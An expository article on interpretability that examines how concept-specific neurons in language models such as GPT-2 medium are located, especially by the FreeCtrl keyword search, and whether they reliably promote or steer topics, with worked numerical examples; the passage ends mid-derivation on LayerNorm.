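# Concept-Specific Units in Language Models: How They Are Located and Whether They Can Be Used for Control

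## What counts as a unit, and when is one about a topic?

A language model is a program that predicts how a text continues. Researchers have found parts inside such models that seem to correspond to a single topic or attribute, such as politics, sports, or a particular person. A concept-specific unit is such a part, small enough to be identified by its position in the network. Studying these units might show how a model represents what it has learned. They might also be used to control what the model writes. For example, strengthening a unit that corresponds to politics could make the model write about politics.

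The idea that a concept has a place in a network is old and has long been doubted. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), goes back to 1986, when Geoffrey Hinton and his co-authors discussed concepts represented across several units. In the same year, Hinton showed that networks learn such representations and that single neurons in them can still encode features a person can interpret.

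*FreeCtrl* (Feng, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) takes the localised view very literally. It lists positions inside GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, with a word beside each, such as "election" at (17, 1620), "government" at (22, 3127) and "football" at (17, 573). The method then uses the listed parts to push the model's output towards politics or sports, without any training. To judge such a list, one has to know what is at (17, 1620) and in what sense it could be about elections.

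### Inside GPT-2 medium

The version of GPT-2 in question is *GPT-2 Medium*, which has 355 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), according to its Hugging Face model card. The model processes text as tokens, each a word or a piece of a word, from a fixed vocabulary of 50,257. It was trained to predict the next token from the ones before it, so at each point in a text it produces a probability for every token in the vocabulary. To generate text, it picks one token, appends it and runs again.

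The model looks up a vector for each token, here a list of 1,024 numbers. This vector then goes through 24 layers, each with two parts. Attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and the feed-forward layer, also called the MLP, works on one token position at a time. Each part computes an output of the same length as the vector and adds it to the vector. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running total the residual stream. What one layer adds stays in the stream unless a later layer cancels it. After the last layer, the model multiplies the stream by an output matrix to get one score for each token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities.

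The units on FreeCtrl's list belong to the feed-forward layers. Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, write the output of one such layer as a sum:

FFN(x) = f(x·k₁) v₁ + f(x·k₂) v₂ + … + f(x·kₙ) vₙ

Here x is the residual stream at the current token, after rescaling. Each kᵢ is a key vector of 1,024 numbers fixed by training. The dot product x·kᵢ multiplies the two vectors number by number and adds up the results, so it is large when x points the same way as the key. The activation function f, which is GELU in GPT-2, leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and brings negative ones close to zero. The result, f(x·kᵢ), is the coefficient mᵢ, a single number that scales the value vector vᵢ, which also consists of 1,024 fixed numbers. The layer does this for each of its n neurons and adds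 the n scaled value vectors to the stream.

A neuron is one term of the sum, made up of a key, a coefficient and a value vector. The key and the value vector are the same for every text, while the coefficient changes from token to token. The arithmetic doesn't require the key and the value vector to relate to the same topic, which causes much of the trouble with "politics units".

The formula leaves out two minor terms that *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) includes. One is a constant inside f, which shifts the point at which a neuron becomes active. The other is a constant vector added after the sum, which belongs to no neuron. Newer models also compute the coefficient differently. In Llama, according to *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026), a neuron has two vectors that take input from the stream, called "gate" and "up", and one output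 vector, called "down", but the output is still a sum of scaled value vectors.

### Counting and addressing the units

GPT-2 medium has 24 feed-forward layers of 4,096 neurons each, which gives 98,304 value vectors of 1,024 numbers each. These vectors account for about 100 million of the model's parameters and the keys for as many again, so the key-value pairs make up more than half of the model. Every token goes through all the pairs, but only a few value vectors get a large coefficient on any given token.

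An address gives the layer first and the index within the layer second, so (17, 1620) is value vector 1620 of layer 17. Other researchers write this as L17.1620. The layers run from 0 to 23, and Feng and colleagues list "republic" at (0, 2991) and "game" at (23, 1928). The layer number shows how much of the computation has already happened. The index is only a label, because the terms of a sum can come in any order, so neuron 1620 has no more to do with neuron 1621 than with neuron 9. An address is of no use in a model with different weights.

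One reason to take the neuron as the unit, rather than one of the 1,024 numbers in the residual stream, is that f acts on each neuron separately. The numbers in the stream have no special standing because, as Elhage and colleagues point out, one could rotate the whole stream, along with every matrix that touches it, without changing the model's behavior. Wilam (2026), in *Calibrated concept profiles*, adds the practical reason that a neuron is part of the model itself, with no second trained network in between, and a researcher can remove it to test what it does. Wilam also acknowledges the standard objection that a single neuron can mix several meanings.

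A neuron contributes one term to the sum that forms an MLP layer's output. It has a specific location, given by its layer and index, and a fixed value vector. A direction is a vector in the residual stream that represents a concept. Many neurons across many layers can each contribute a little to it, so it usually has no single location in the network.

### Four claims about a politics unit

Somebody who calls a neuron a politics unit may mean any of four things.

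**It responds to political text.** The neuron's coefficient is higher on political text than on other text. To check this, a researcher runs the model on examples and records the coefficients without changing anything. The result depends on the examples. Wilam, who studies neurons for programming constructs such as the for loop, compares prompts that contain a real loop with prompts where the word "for" appears only in a comment or string, and subtracts one average from the other. Without that subtraction, a neuron for the word would be mistaken for a neuron for the loop. A politics neuron needs the same check, since it may respond to "party" as strongly in text about a birthday as in text about an election.

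**It promotes political words.** Adding the neuron's value vector to the stream makes tokens such as "vote" or "senator" more likely. This claim is about the neuron's output, regardless of what activates it. One can test it by raising the coefficient and observing the output, or by examining the weights through vocabulary projection, which multiplies the value vector by the output matrix. Feng and colleagues built FreeCtrl's list by giving each value vector a very large coefficient and selecting the ones that made a keyword most probable. The entry for "election" is therefore evidence that (17, 1620) can promote the word, but it doesn't show whether the neuron is active when people write about elections.

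The first two claims often do not hold together, because a neuron can respond to text on a topic without promoting the words that come next in it. *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020), which introduced the vocabulary of keys and values for these layers, conjectured that a key captures a pattern in the input and its value vector represents the tokens that tend to follow that pattern. If so, a neuron that responds to political text would also promote the words that come next in political text. But in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) found neurons in retrained copies of GPT-2 medium that lower the probability of a class of tokens, such as years, even though they are active far more often when the next token is one of that class. From their activations alone, the neurons that suppress years would look like ordinary year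 neurons. The researchers guess that such neurons correct the model's confidence when a year is plausible but not certain.

What activates a unit and what it promotes can also differ without being opposed. Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, describe a unit that is active mostly on sentences about business competition and promotes words to do with war, as in "trade war" or "bidding war". They compared two descriptions of each of 100 units in a sparse autoencoder (a second network trained to split a model's activations into parts), one based on the unit's inputs and the other on its effect on the vocabulary. The two descriptions were similar for 41 units and had no clear relation for 13. For the other 46, either one description was broader or the two covered different aspects that made sense together. They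 kept only descriptions that passed their tests, so poor labelling does not easily explain the mismatch.

**The model needs the neuron for political text.** Researchers can test this by ablation, which means setting the neuron's coefficient to zero or otherwise removing its contribution, then checking whether the model gets worse at political text. *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (2026) calls a component necessary when removing it reliably damages the behaviour, but adds that this does not identify what information the component carries. Removing a neuron that supports grammar, for example, would damage political text and other text too. The damage therefore counts as evidence for a politics unit only if it is larger on political text than elsewhere. Ablation can also miss a neuron that the model normally uses. Gurnee and colleagues found many near-duplicate neurons,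 and removing one may have little effect if another can replace it.

**Changing it is enough to produce political text.** A researcher tests this by raising the coefficient on a neutral prompt and checking whether the model writes about politics. Steering depends on this claim, which is stronger than the second because a passage about politics takes more than one likelier word. A unit can also be necessary for a behaviour without being sufficient to produce it. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) illustrates this with a small circuit for the words "Nobel Peace", using a technique that copies activations between an intact run of the model and a corrupted one. Copying corrupted activations into the intact run shows that an attention head, a neuron and the word embeddings are all necessary. Copying intact activations into the corrupted run identifies only the neuron, since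 neither of the others restores the behaviour by itself. Even the neuron's result falls short of what steering requires, because it restores a behaviour the prompt already called for, whereas steering has to bring politics into a prompt that did not call for it.

The surrounding text limits what changing a model's activations can do. Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, added concept directions to the activations of four models. As long as the text stayed fluent, about 94.5% of the added probability went to the 2.5% of tokens that were already most likely. They also found that the same direction could promote its concept in one context and suppress it in another.

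### A worked example

A made-up model, small enough to compute by hand, shows that some of these claims can be true while others are false. Its residual stream has two numbers. The first is 2 in political text and −2 in sports text. The second determines which of the model's two words comes next. It is the score for "vote", and its negative is the score for "goal". Earlier layers leave the second number at 0 in political text and at −3 in sports text, where they have detected signs of a match report.

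One feed-forward layer has three neurons, A, B and C, and its f turns negative numbers into zero. All three have the key (1, 0), so each has a coefficient of 2 on political text and 0 on sports text. A and B have the value vector (0, 1), and C has (0, −0.5).

| Text and change | Second number after the layer | Probability of "vote" |
|---|---|---|
| Political, no change | 0 + 2 + 2 − 1 = 3 | 99.8% |
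| Political, remove A | 1 | 88% |
| Political, remove A and B | −1 | 12% |
| Political, remove C | 4 | 99.97% |
| Sports, no change | −3 | 0.2% |
| Sports, set A's coefficient to 2 | −1 | 12% |
| Sports, set A's coefficient to 5 | 2 | 98% |

All three neurons respond equally well to political text. A and B promote "vote", but C suppresses it, so removing C makes the output more political. Without A, "vote" is still the likelier word because of B, but its probability drops by about twelve points, so whether the model needs A depends on the standard used. Setting A to the coefficient it has on real political text is not enough to make "vote" the likelier word in the match report. A coefficient of 5 is enough, but A never reaches that value by itself on either text, so this result shows what A can force rather than what it normally does.

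Real models contain units that pass the first test but fail both intervention tests. In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) asked Gemma 2-2B-it, a small Google model, about real and invented things, such as the capital of "Norlandia". A single neuron in layer 15 distinguished the invented names from the real ones with 88% accuracy. Removing the 500 neurons in that layer that best separated the two kinds did not change the model's behaviour. A sparse-autoencoder unit was active on 88% of the invented names and none of the real ones, but multiplying its activity by up to 50 did not make the model refuse more often. The ablation covered only one layer, and other layers may carry the same signal, so it does not prove that the model does not use those neurons.

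Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) give the general rule in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*. Recording activations supports a claim about association, but only an intervention supports a claim about what a change would do under the tested conditions. We can therefore use a list of neurons that are active on political text to answer the first of the four questions, and a list like FreeCtrl's to answer the second.

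## Do single value vectors promote recognisable concepts?

Calling (17, 1620) an "election" vector means claiming that adding it to the residual stream makes certain words more likely. We can use the output matrix to estimate which words, without running the model on any text. Researchers have checked whether the resulting word lists make sense to a reader and whether they match what the model does.

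### From a vector to a list of words

The output matrix holds one vector for each token in the vocabulary. Write e_w for the vector of token w and x for the residual stream. The score of w is then e_w · x. The softmax function takes the exponential of every score and divides by the total, so before that division w has an unnormalised probability of exp(e_w · x). Geva and colleagues work out what happens when a neuron adds its value vector v, scaled by its coefficient m:

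exp(e_w · (x + m v)) = exp(e_w · x) × exp(e_w · m v)

The neuron therefore multiplies each token's unnormalised probability by exp(e_w · m v). In the exponent, only m depends on the text. Geva and colleagues call the remaining factor, e_w · v, the token's static score. Vocabulary projection computes this score for every token and sorts the tokens by it. A positive m changes the strength of the effect but not the order of the tokens.

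In an invented three-word vocabulary, a value vector might have static scores of 1 for "vote", −0.5 for "goal" and 0.2 for "rain".

| Word | Score before | Static score | Probability before | With m = 2 | With m = −2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| vote | 1 | 1 | 21.2% | 62.6% | 2.9% |
| goal | 1 | −0.5 | 21.2% | 3.1% | 58.1% |
| rain | 2 | 0.2 | 57.6% | 34.3% | 39.0% |

With m = 2, the vector multiplies the unnormalised probability of "vote" by about 7.4, of "rain" by 1.5 and of "goal" by 0.37. "Rain" still loses probability, because "vote" gains so much more and the probabilities must sum to 100%. A positive static score therefore doesn't guarantee that a word becomes more likely. With m = −2, the ranking reverses and the same vector promotes "goal".

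The derivation leaves out the rescaling that GPT-2 applies to the stream before the output matrix. Geva and colleagues computed the top 30 tokens of every value vector with and without a comparable rescaling. Of the tokens that appeared on either list, an average of 64.5% appeared on both, while for random vectors the overlap was close to zero. Leaving out the rescaling changes some of a vector's top tokens, but probably not the concept they suggest.

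### Do the words follow from the text that activates the neuron?

*Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* tested its conjecture about keys and values on WikiLM, a 16-layer language model trained on Wikipedia text. The researchers sampled 160 keys, ten from each layer. For each key, they took the 25 sentence beginnings from the training data that produced the highest coefficients, and graduate students looked for patterns that recurred in at least three of them. They found at least one pattern for every key, and the patterns covered between 65% and 80% of the sentence beginnings.

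In layers 1 to 9 most patterns were shallow, often just a shared last word. One neuron in layer 5 was active on text ending in "press", whether a player had to press a button or somebody had spoken to the press. Topics such as TV shows became more common from layer 10 upwards. The students found an average of 3.6 patterns per neuron, even though they looked only at the texts that activated each neuron most. This is evidence against the idea of one concept per neuron.

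The researchers then projected the value vectors onto the vocabulary and compared each vector's top token with the next word in the text that activated its neuron most. The two almost never matched in layers 1 to 10, but the match rate rose to 3.5% in the upper layers. Random guessing would give 0.0004%, so what activates these neurons is linked to what they promote. The link is weak by this measure, but the measure is strict because it counts a closely related word as a miss. Individual vectors varied widely. One vector's top token was "part", which was the next word in 92% of the 50 texts that activated its neuron most. For another, whose top token was "jail", the figure was 4%.

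Single neurons also rarely determine a layer's output. A typical input activated between 10% and 50% of a layer's 4,096 neurons. In at least 68% of cases, the top word of the layer's combined output differed from the top word of every value vector in that layer.

### Reading the top thirty words

Geva and colleagues (2022) tested a weaker claim, that a value vector promotes a recognisable group of words, even if none of them is the next word in a particular text. They sampled ten value vectors per layer, 160 from WikiLM and 120 from the 12-layer version of GPT-2. Graduate students read the 30 top-scoring tokens of each vector and marked any pattern shared by at least four tokens. A pattern could be semantic, such as food and drink, or syntactic, such as past-tense verbs. For WikiLM, whose vocabulary is full of names, they could also mark names. For comparison, they did the same with random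 vectors that had the mean and spread of the real ones, and with the summed outputs of whole layers.

| Share of top tokens that fit a concept | GPT-2 | WikiLM |
|---|---|---|
| Single value vectors | 37% | 55.1% |
| Random vectors | 16% | 22.7% |
| Whole-layer outputs | 46% | 39.4% |
| Whole-layer outputs, without stopwords and punctuation | 11.8% | 19.7% |

The whole-layer figure for GPT-2 looks high only because most of the matching tokens were punctuation marks or words like "the". When those tokens are excluded, single value vectors are much easier to interpret than the sums they go into, which supports treating the single vector as the unit.

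The results are less impressive when compared with random vectors. In GPT-2, about 11 of a value vector's 30 words fit a concept, against about 5 for a random vector. For semantic concepts alone, the shares are 24.9% and 4%. The gap in percentage points is about the same, but the value vectors' share is about six times the random share instead of just over twice. In WikiLM, the annotators found no semantic or syntactic concepts in the random vectors.

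Geva and colleagues think these figures are too low. The annotators saw words without context, many of them rare, ambiguous or fragments, and needed 8.5 minutes per vector on average. Some patterns, such as villages in Europe near rivers, also required outside knowledge to recognise. This is plausible, but the results for random vectors show that people also find groups of four related words in noise, and some of the 37% probably consists of such groups.

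An average also doesn't show how much the vectors differ. Geva and colleagues picked ten vectors by hand for a test on toxic text, and even these vary in their top tokens. One in layer 18 promotes almost only forms of "thank" and "apologise". One in layer 15 has "safe" and "safer" near the top, but also "neither", "course" and "cart". FreeCtrl's positions are also selected, by keyword, so they could promote much clearer concepts than a random sample would, but we can't tell from the 37% whether they do.

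### Promotion and suppression

A layer could bring a word to the top of the ranking by promoting it or by suppressing other words. To find out which, Geva and colleagues ran 2,000 examples of Wikipedia text through a larger GPT-2 with the dimensions of GPT-2 medium. In each layer they took the ten neurons with the largest contributions, measured as the size of the coefficient times the length of the value vector. They then examined the exponent e_w · m v for tokens that had just risen to the top and stayed there until the end, and for tokens that had just lost the top place.

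For the rising tokens, the highest of the ten scores averaged 8.5, the lowest −4.9 and the mean 1.3. For the falling tokens, the figures were 4.0, −3.6 and 0.1. The falling tokens' positive and negative scores nearly cancelled out, though they should have been clearly negative if layers worked mainly by suppression. These tokens seem to have lost their place because others rose, like "rain" in the table above. WikiLM showed the same pattern with smaller numbers. Geva and colleagues concluded that feed-forward layers build predictions mainly by promoting words.

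I would put less weight on "mainly" than on "promoting".

In most layers, the ten neurons account for only about 5% of the total contribution, so the thousands of neurons that contribute less could behave differently. In the last two layers, some of the largest contributions also sharply lower the leading token's score.

Some neurons in GPT-2 medium, such as those for years, also specialise in suppression, and Gurnee and colleagues located them from the distribution of their token scores alone. They used kurtosis, which is high when a few tokens have extreme scores and the rest lie close to the average. The neuron promotes those few tokens if their scores are positive and suppresses them if the scores are negative, as one neuron does with tokens that contain an opening parenthesis. Partition neurons affect most of the vocabulary at once. One of them raises the scores of tokens that begin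 with a space and lowers the scores of those that don't. An annotator looking for a topic in its top 30 words might well find none, although the neuron has a clear function.

### Why early layers are harder to read

Vocabulary projection treats v as if the neuron added it just before the output matrix. But a vector from layer 3 of GPT-2 medium has twenty more layers ahead of it, which take it as input and add other vectors in response. The projection captures the direct effect of v on the scores and omits its indirect effect through those layers.

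The same problem affects the logit lens, which applies the projection to the whole residual stream. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) reviews the evidence. The method assumes that the middle layers use the same coordinates as the last one, but the stream's statistics differ more between layers that are further apart. The readings are biased towards certain tokens and unreliable in early layers. The method fails entirely on some models, including BLOOM and OPT.

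Two methods try to fix this. The tuned lens trains a correction for each layer so that its reading matches the model's final output, but it tends to show the final answer and miss the intermediate concepts. The Jacobian lens estimates how a small change at a given layer would change the output, averages this over many prompts, and uses the resulting matrix J in place of the later layers. For a value vector v, this would mean ranking tokens by e_w · (J v) instead of e_w · v. According to the survey by Barez and colleagues, Gurnee and others (2026) found that the Jacobian lens was still noisy in the early layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model, and most informative at roughly 38% to 92% of the model's depth.

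Geva and colleagues found concepts in every layer of GPT-2, which counts against the view that early projections are meaningless. But the share of matching tokens varied between 20% and 65% across layers, and 20% is barely above the 16% for random vectors. A projection alone would be weak evidence for an entry such as "republic" at (0, 2991) on FreeCtrl's list, which is in the first layer.

### Gated neurons can reverse their effect

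Most of these experiments used models with an older kind of feed-forward layer. *Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?* (2026) describes a gated design, SwiGLU, as common in language models, including the PaLM, LLaMA and Qwen families. A gated neuron has two input vectors, and its coefficient is a product:

m = Swish(w_gate · x) × (w_in · x)

Swish has nearly the same shape as GELU, so the gate largely determines whether the neuron is active. The other factor can be positive or negative, so the coefficient can be too. The same neuron can therefore add its value vector in one context and subtract it in another (Gerstner and Schütze, 2025, *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*). In the three-word example, the sign determines whether the neuron promotes "vote" or "goal". GPT-2's coefficients can be negative too, but GELU never goes below about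 −0.17, so the reversal is usually slight.

Gerstner and Schütze also note that flipping the signs of both w_in and the value vector leaves a gated neuron's behaviour unchanged but swaps the top and bottom of its vocabulary projection. Whether "vote" comes first or last on the list is therefore arbitrary, and the list can't show that the neuron promotes the word unless we also know the sign of its coefficient. For example, neuron 10972 in layer 30 of the open model OLMo-7B promotes "when" through negative coefficients, so "when" is at the bottom of its list, and anyone reading only the top would miss it.

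Gerstner and Schütze compared the input and output vectors of every neuron in 12 gated models. They call it enrichment when a neuron detects a direction and adds more of it to the stream, and depletion when the neuron reduces that direction. In Llama-3.2-3B, about a quarter of all neurons write to a direction they detect, rising to half in layers 7 to 11. More than 80% of these strengthen the direction, provided the gate is open. The balance shifts towards depletion in the last few layers, so a late neuron that detects political content could be one that reduces it. In GPT-2, depletion neurons are mostly in the earlier layers, so findings about where such neurons lie don't carry over from old models to new ones. The classification is based only on the weights, and Gerstner and Schütze had not yet run ablations to confirm what the neurons do.

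A simple remedy is to count each gated neuron as two units, one for each sign. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) did this in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* and gave the two units opposite output vectors. They tested how easily one could tell apart the examples that activate different units. When the test used only the strongest activations, the split neurons scored about as well as units from a transcoder, a second network that learns to imitate the feed-forward layer. Their scores dropped when the test included weaker activations, where a neuron responds to several unrelated things.

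### One vector, several concepts

Splitting by sign still leaves vectors that mix word groups. In *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026) compared the kurtosis of value vectors that earlier researchers had linked to single concepts with that of random neurons from the same layers. The median concept vector had a higher kurtosis than 90% of the random neurons in Llama-2-7B and 95% in OLMo-7B. Checking for high kurtosis is therefore a quick way to look for clean vectors, though it doesn't prove that a vector is clean.

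For the rest, Avrahamy and colleagues developed a method called ROTATE, which turns a neuron's vector towards a nearby direction with higher kurtosis, with a penalty for moving too far from the original. It then masks the tokens that stand out in that direction and repeats the process, 50 times per vector. They call the resulting directions vocabulary channels. To test the channels, they removed one from a neuron's output vector and prompted the model to put what was left into words. The removed channel's words became 87% to 90% less frequent. When they removed a different channel of the same neuron, those words became 14% to 24% more frequent on average, although results varied widely between cases.

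A single value vector can therefore contain several word groups that researchers can separate by editing the weights. Changing the coefficient does not separate them, because it scales the whole vector. If a neuron promotes both election words and sports results, for example, raising its coefficient promotes both. Reading further down the ordinary projection does not replace the decomposition. When Avrahamy and colleagues repeatedly took the top tokens and masked them on Gemma-2, the results were no better than chance.

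### Do the word lists predict what the model writes?

A word list may look coherent and still be a poor guide to the text the unit produces. Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested this by comparing three ways of describing a unit. The first uses the texts that activate it most. The second uses the top and bottom 50 tokens of its vocabulary projection. The third, TokenChange, raises the unit's activation on 32 random prompts and records which tokens' scores change most. A language model turned the evidence from each method into a short description.

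They then tested each description against the unit's inputs and outputs. For the input test, they had a language model write sentences that should or should not activate the unit. For the output test, they set the unit to several fixed values while the model under study continued open-ended prompts such as "I think". A judge model was shown the resulting texts alongside texts from two other units and had to pick the set that fitted the description, so guessing would succeed one time in three.

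Activating texts generally gave better descriptions of a unit's inputs, while the two output-based methods gave better descriptions of its effects. For sparse-autoencoder units in the residual stream of Gemma-2, the judge chose correctly 56.5% of the time with projection-based descriptions and 49.2% with descriptions based on activating texts. Combining all three kinds of evidence usually worked best. The researchers estimate that output-based descriptions take two to three orders of magnitude less compute. Prompts built from these descriptions and their tokens also activated 62% of the residual-stream units that had seemed inactive, but only 9.1% of such units in the feed-forward layers.

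The output test matters most for steering, and feed-forward units did worse on it than residual-stream units. The best descriptions of feed-forward units scored 45% to 50%, against about 66% in the residual stream. Gur-Arieh and colleagues suggest that feed-forward layers change the stream gradually, which may make their units harder to steer with. Projection also did worse in early layers than in later ones. In GPT-2 small, the judge picked the right text 38.3% of the time (±2.9 points) when given projection-based descriptions of feed-forward units, only just above the 33.3% expected from guessing. Those units came from a sparse autoencoder, and GPT-2 small is a weaker model than GPT-2 medium, so the figure is only indirect evidence about FreeCtrl's value vectors.

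## How are keywords linked to positions in the network?

FreeCtrl reverses vocabulary projection, which starts from a vector and returns words. It starts from a word, such as "election", and looks for the vectors that promote it. Feng and colleagues did this by trying every value vector in GPT-2 medium.

### Choosing and filtering the keywords

Feng and colleagues first collected 200 to 300 keywords for each attribute, a step that doesn't involve the network's layers. For topics such as politics and sports, they took words from RelatedWords, a website that lists associated terms. For positive and negative sentiment, they used AFINN, a published sentiment lexicon.

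Some of the collected words fit other attributes just as well, so a filter removes the worst cases. For a keyword z of attribute aᵢ, it computes

G(z) = r(z, aᵢ) × (|A| − 1) / Σ r(z, aⱼ)

where the sum runs over all the other attributes aⱼ and |A| is the number of attributes. The function r is cosine similarity, which is high when the vectors representing two words point in similar directions. G(z) is therefore the word's similarity to its own attribute divided by its average similarity to the others. Feng and colleagues dropped every keyword with a G below 1.

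With invented similarities, three candidates for the politics list might come out like this:

| Candidate | Politics | Sports | Business | Technology | G for politics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| election | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 3.0 |
| trade | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 1.29 |
| goal | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.57 |

The filter drops "goal" but keeps "trade", even though "trade" is closer to business than to politics. This is because it compares politics with the average of the other topics, not with the closest one. "Trade" would also pass the filter for business, with a G of 2, so it could contribute vectors to both control centers. The outcome also depends on which attributes are in the set. If politics and business were the only two, "trade" would score 0.75 for politics and the filter would drop it.

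### Searching all the value vectors

Feng and colleagues set the coefficient of one value vector to 50, ran GPT-2 and recorded the probability of every token in the vocabulary. They repeated this for each of the 98,304 value vectors, producing a grid of about 4.9 billion probabilities with one row per vector and one column per token.

The vectors for "election" are those whose rows have the k highest probabilities in the "election" column. Feng and colleagues used k = 30 when controlling a single attribute. The control center for politics is the union of the vectors chosen for all the politics keywords, so a vector chosen for several keywords appears only once.

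These are the positions they print for politics and sports:

| Politics keyword | Position | Sports keyword | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| politics | (20, 1651) | sports | (14, 1078) |
| government | (22, 3127) | champion | (21, 4020) |
| election | (17, 1620) | football | (17, 573) |
| republic | (0, 2991) | game | (23, 1928) |
| state | (19, 84) | coach | (17, 1773) |

Feng and colleagues print one position per word, although the search keeps 30. The printed positions are apparently the top-ranked ones, because for "champion" the paper also mentions the second-ranked position, (12, 2719).

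Unlike vocabulary projection, the search runs the whole model, so it can in principle find a vector in layer 0 that promotes "republic" only through its effect on later layers.

But the search matches tokens rather than meanings. "State" can mean a country or a condition, and a vector that promotes the token promotes it in both senses. When Feng and colleagues gave politics vectors a weight of 5, GPT-2 continued "This essay discusses" with "a state of state mind". "Us" has the same problem, since they list it as a keyword for the attribute "American" but it is also a pronoun. A word that GPT-2 splits into several tokens has no column of its own, so the formula doesn't cover it.

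### The best vector for a word may favour another word

It is tempting to read "election (17, 1620)" as saying that the vector's main effect is to produce the word "election". The search doesn't require that. It compares vectors within one column, whereas a vector's main effect is the largest number in its row. An invented grid with three vectors and four words shows the difference:

| Vector at weight 50 | vote | election | goal | rain |
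|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 20% | 4% | 6% |
| B | 5% | 8% | 80% | 7% |
| C | 10% | 15% | 5% | 70% |

The best vector for "election" is A, because its 20% is the highest number in that column. But A makes "vote" far more likely than "election". The search returns a position for "election" even though no vector here has it as its top word.

Keeping more than one vector per word brings in weaker matches. With k = 2, the top vectors for both "vote" and "election" are A and C, so these two make up the politics center. If "goal" is the only sports keyword, the sports center consists of B and C. C is then in both centers, although it mostly promotes "rain". Having only three vectors exaggerates the effect, since in GPT-2 a vector has to rank above nearly all of the 98,304 to be in the top 30. But there is no minimum probability in either case, so every keyword gets k vectors, however weakly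 they promote it.

Feng and colleagues report that the top tokens of all the value vectors in GPT-2 together cover at most 20% of its vocabulary, or about 10,000 tokens. The other 40,000 or so are not the top token of any vector, so even the best vector for each of them favours some other token. This figure doesn't show which group "election" belongs to, and common words may well be over-represented among the top tokens.

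### What the positions have in common

The full list has five keywords for each of 13 attributes, and two pairs of keywords in it are real examples of this. Under the attribute "Asian", "Japan" and "Singapore" have the same position, (18, 1794). Under technology, "technology" and "robotics" share (0, 3260). A vector can have only one top token, barring an exact tie, so for at least one word in each pair, the best vector's top token is a different word.

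The best vector for both "Japan" and "Singapore", (18, 1794), might promote Asian countries in general, which would suit topic control better than a vector for a single name. We can't confirm this from the list, because it doesn't show what else the vector promotes. "Korea" and "China" are under the same attribute, but their best vectors are (7, 2880) and (19, 3818).

Of the 65 entries, 53 are in the upper half of the network, layers 12 to 23. This fits the earlier finding that value vectors in upper layers are easier to connect with words. But five entries are in layer 0: "republic", "corrupt" and three of the five technology keywords ("technology", "robotics" and "engineering").

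For every attribute, the keywords are linked to positions scattered across the network. The five politics positions are in five different layers, and the sports positions are in four. The term "control center" refers to a list of these positions, not a single region of the network.

### How large is a control center?

The list is also much longer than the printed examples suggest. With 200 to 300 keywords and 30 vectors for each, the search makes 6,000 to 9,000 selections per attribute, equivalent to 6% to 9% of all the value vectors in GPT-2 medium. The shared positions show that some of these selections are duplicates, but the number of distinct vectors is likely still large.

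To control several attributes at once, Feng and colleagues raised k to 200. This gives 40,000 to 60,000 selections per attribute, equivalent to 41% to 61% of the value vectors. Two attributes with 300 keywords each would produce 120,000 selections from only 98,304 vectors, so some vectors would be selected more than once. If few of those repeats occurred within a single attribute, the two control centers would overlap heavily.

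At any moment during generation, FreeCtrl gives all the vectors in a center the same weight, so a vector that made its keyword almost certain in the search counts as much as one that barely made the top 30. In each layer, the center adds to the residual stream the sum of its vectors in that layer, multiplied by the common weight. FreeCtrl therefore finds its units one at a time but uses them as one fixed direction per layer, built from many value vectors. If such a direction steers the model towards politics, the effect comes from the sum and should not be credited to a single vector such as (17, 1620).

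### Convergence, diversity and prompt-invariance

Feng and colleagues give three reasons why value vectors should be suitable for control. The first, which they call convergence, is that a vector's output settles into a stable pattern as its weight increases. They concluded this after raising each vector's weight from 1 to 50 and comparing the token ranking at each weight with the ranking at 50. The average Spearman's rank correlation over all the vectors, which is 1 when the rankings are identical, rose with the weight.

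That curve compares each ranking with the ranking at a weight of 50, so the correlation at 50 is 1 by definition, even for a vector whose effect is still changing. Only the values at lower weights are informative. If the correlation is already close to 1 at a weight of 20, for example, the ranking changes little between 20 and 50. Comparing the rankings at 50 and 100 would have been a better test of whether the output had settled.

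Diversity means that the vectors together can promote most of the vocabulary. As the weight rises, their top tokens cover up to 20% of it and their top 50 tokens more than 80%. Randomly chosen top tokens would cover about 86%, and random top-50 lists would cover practically all of it, because 98,304 vectors with 50 places each provide about 98 places for every token. Real value vectors are therefore much more repetitive than random ones. This isn't a defect, as vectors that promote related words should overlap. But high coverage is no sign of specific units, since random rankings would also produce it and a token in a vector's top 50 may appear with 49 unrelated ones.

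The third property, prompt-invariance, means that the first two hold for different prompts. Feng and colleagues repeated their analysis with 35 prompts and report that the results mirrored the earlier ones, but they give no figures. Prompt-invariance would matter a great deal if it held at the weights used for writing, because a unit that promotes "election" after only some prompts would be a poor control.

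### Why the prompt matters so little at a weight of 50

Almost any vector can be expected to produce convergence and prompt-invariance at extreme weights, because of how transformers normalise the residual stream. GPT-2 normalises the stream before each attention and feed-forward layer, and again before the output matrix. This operation, LayerNorm (LN), subtracts the average of the stream's values, divides by their standard deviation, and then applies a fixed adjustment learned in training. Multiplying the whole stream by a positive number therefore has almost no effect on the result.

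Suppose h is the stream that the prompt produces and u is the weight of an added vector v. Then

LN(h + u v) = LN(h/u + v)

because dividing everything by u changes nothing. As u grows, h/u shrinks towards zero, and what remains is LN(v). The prompt affects the result only through h.

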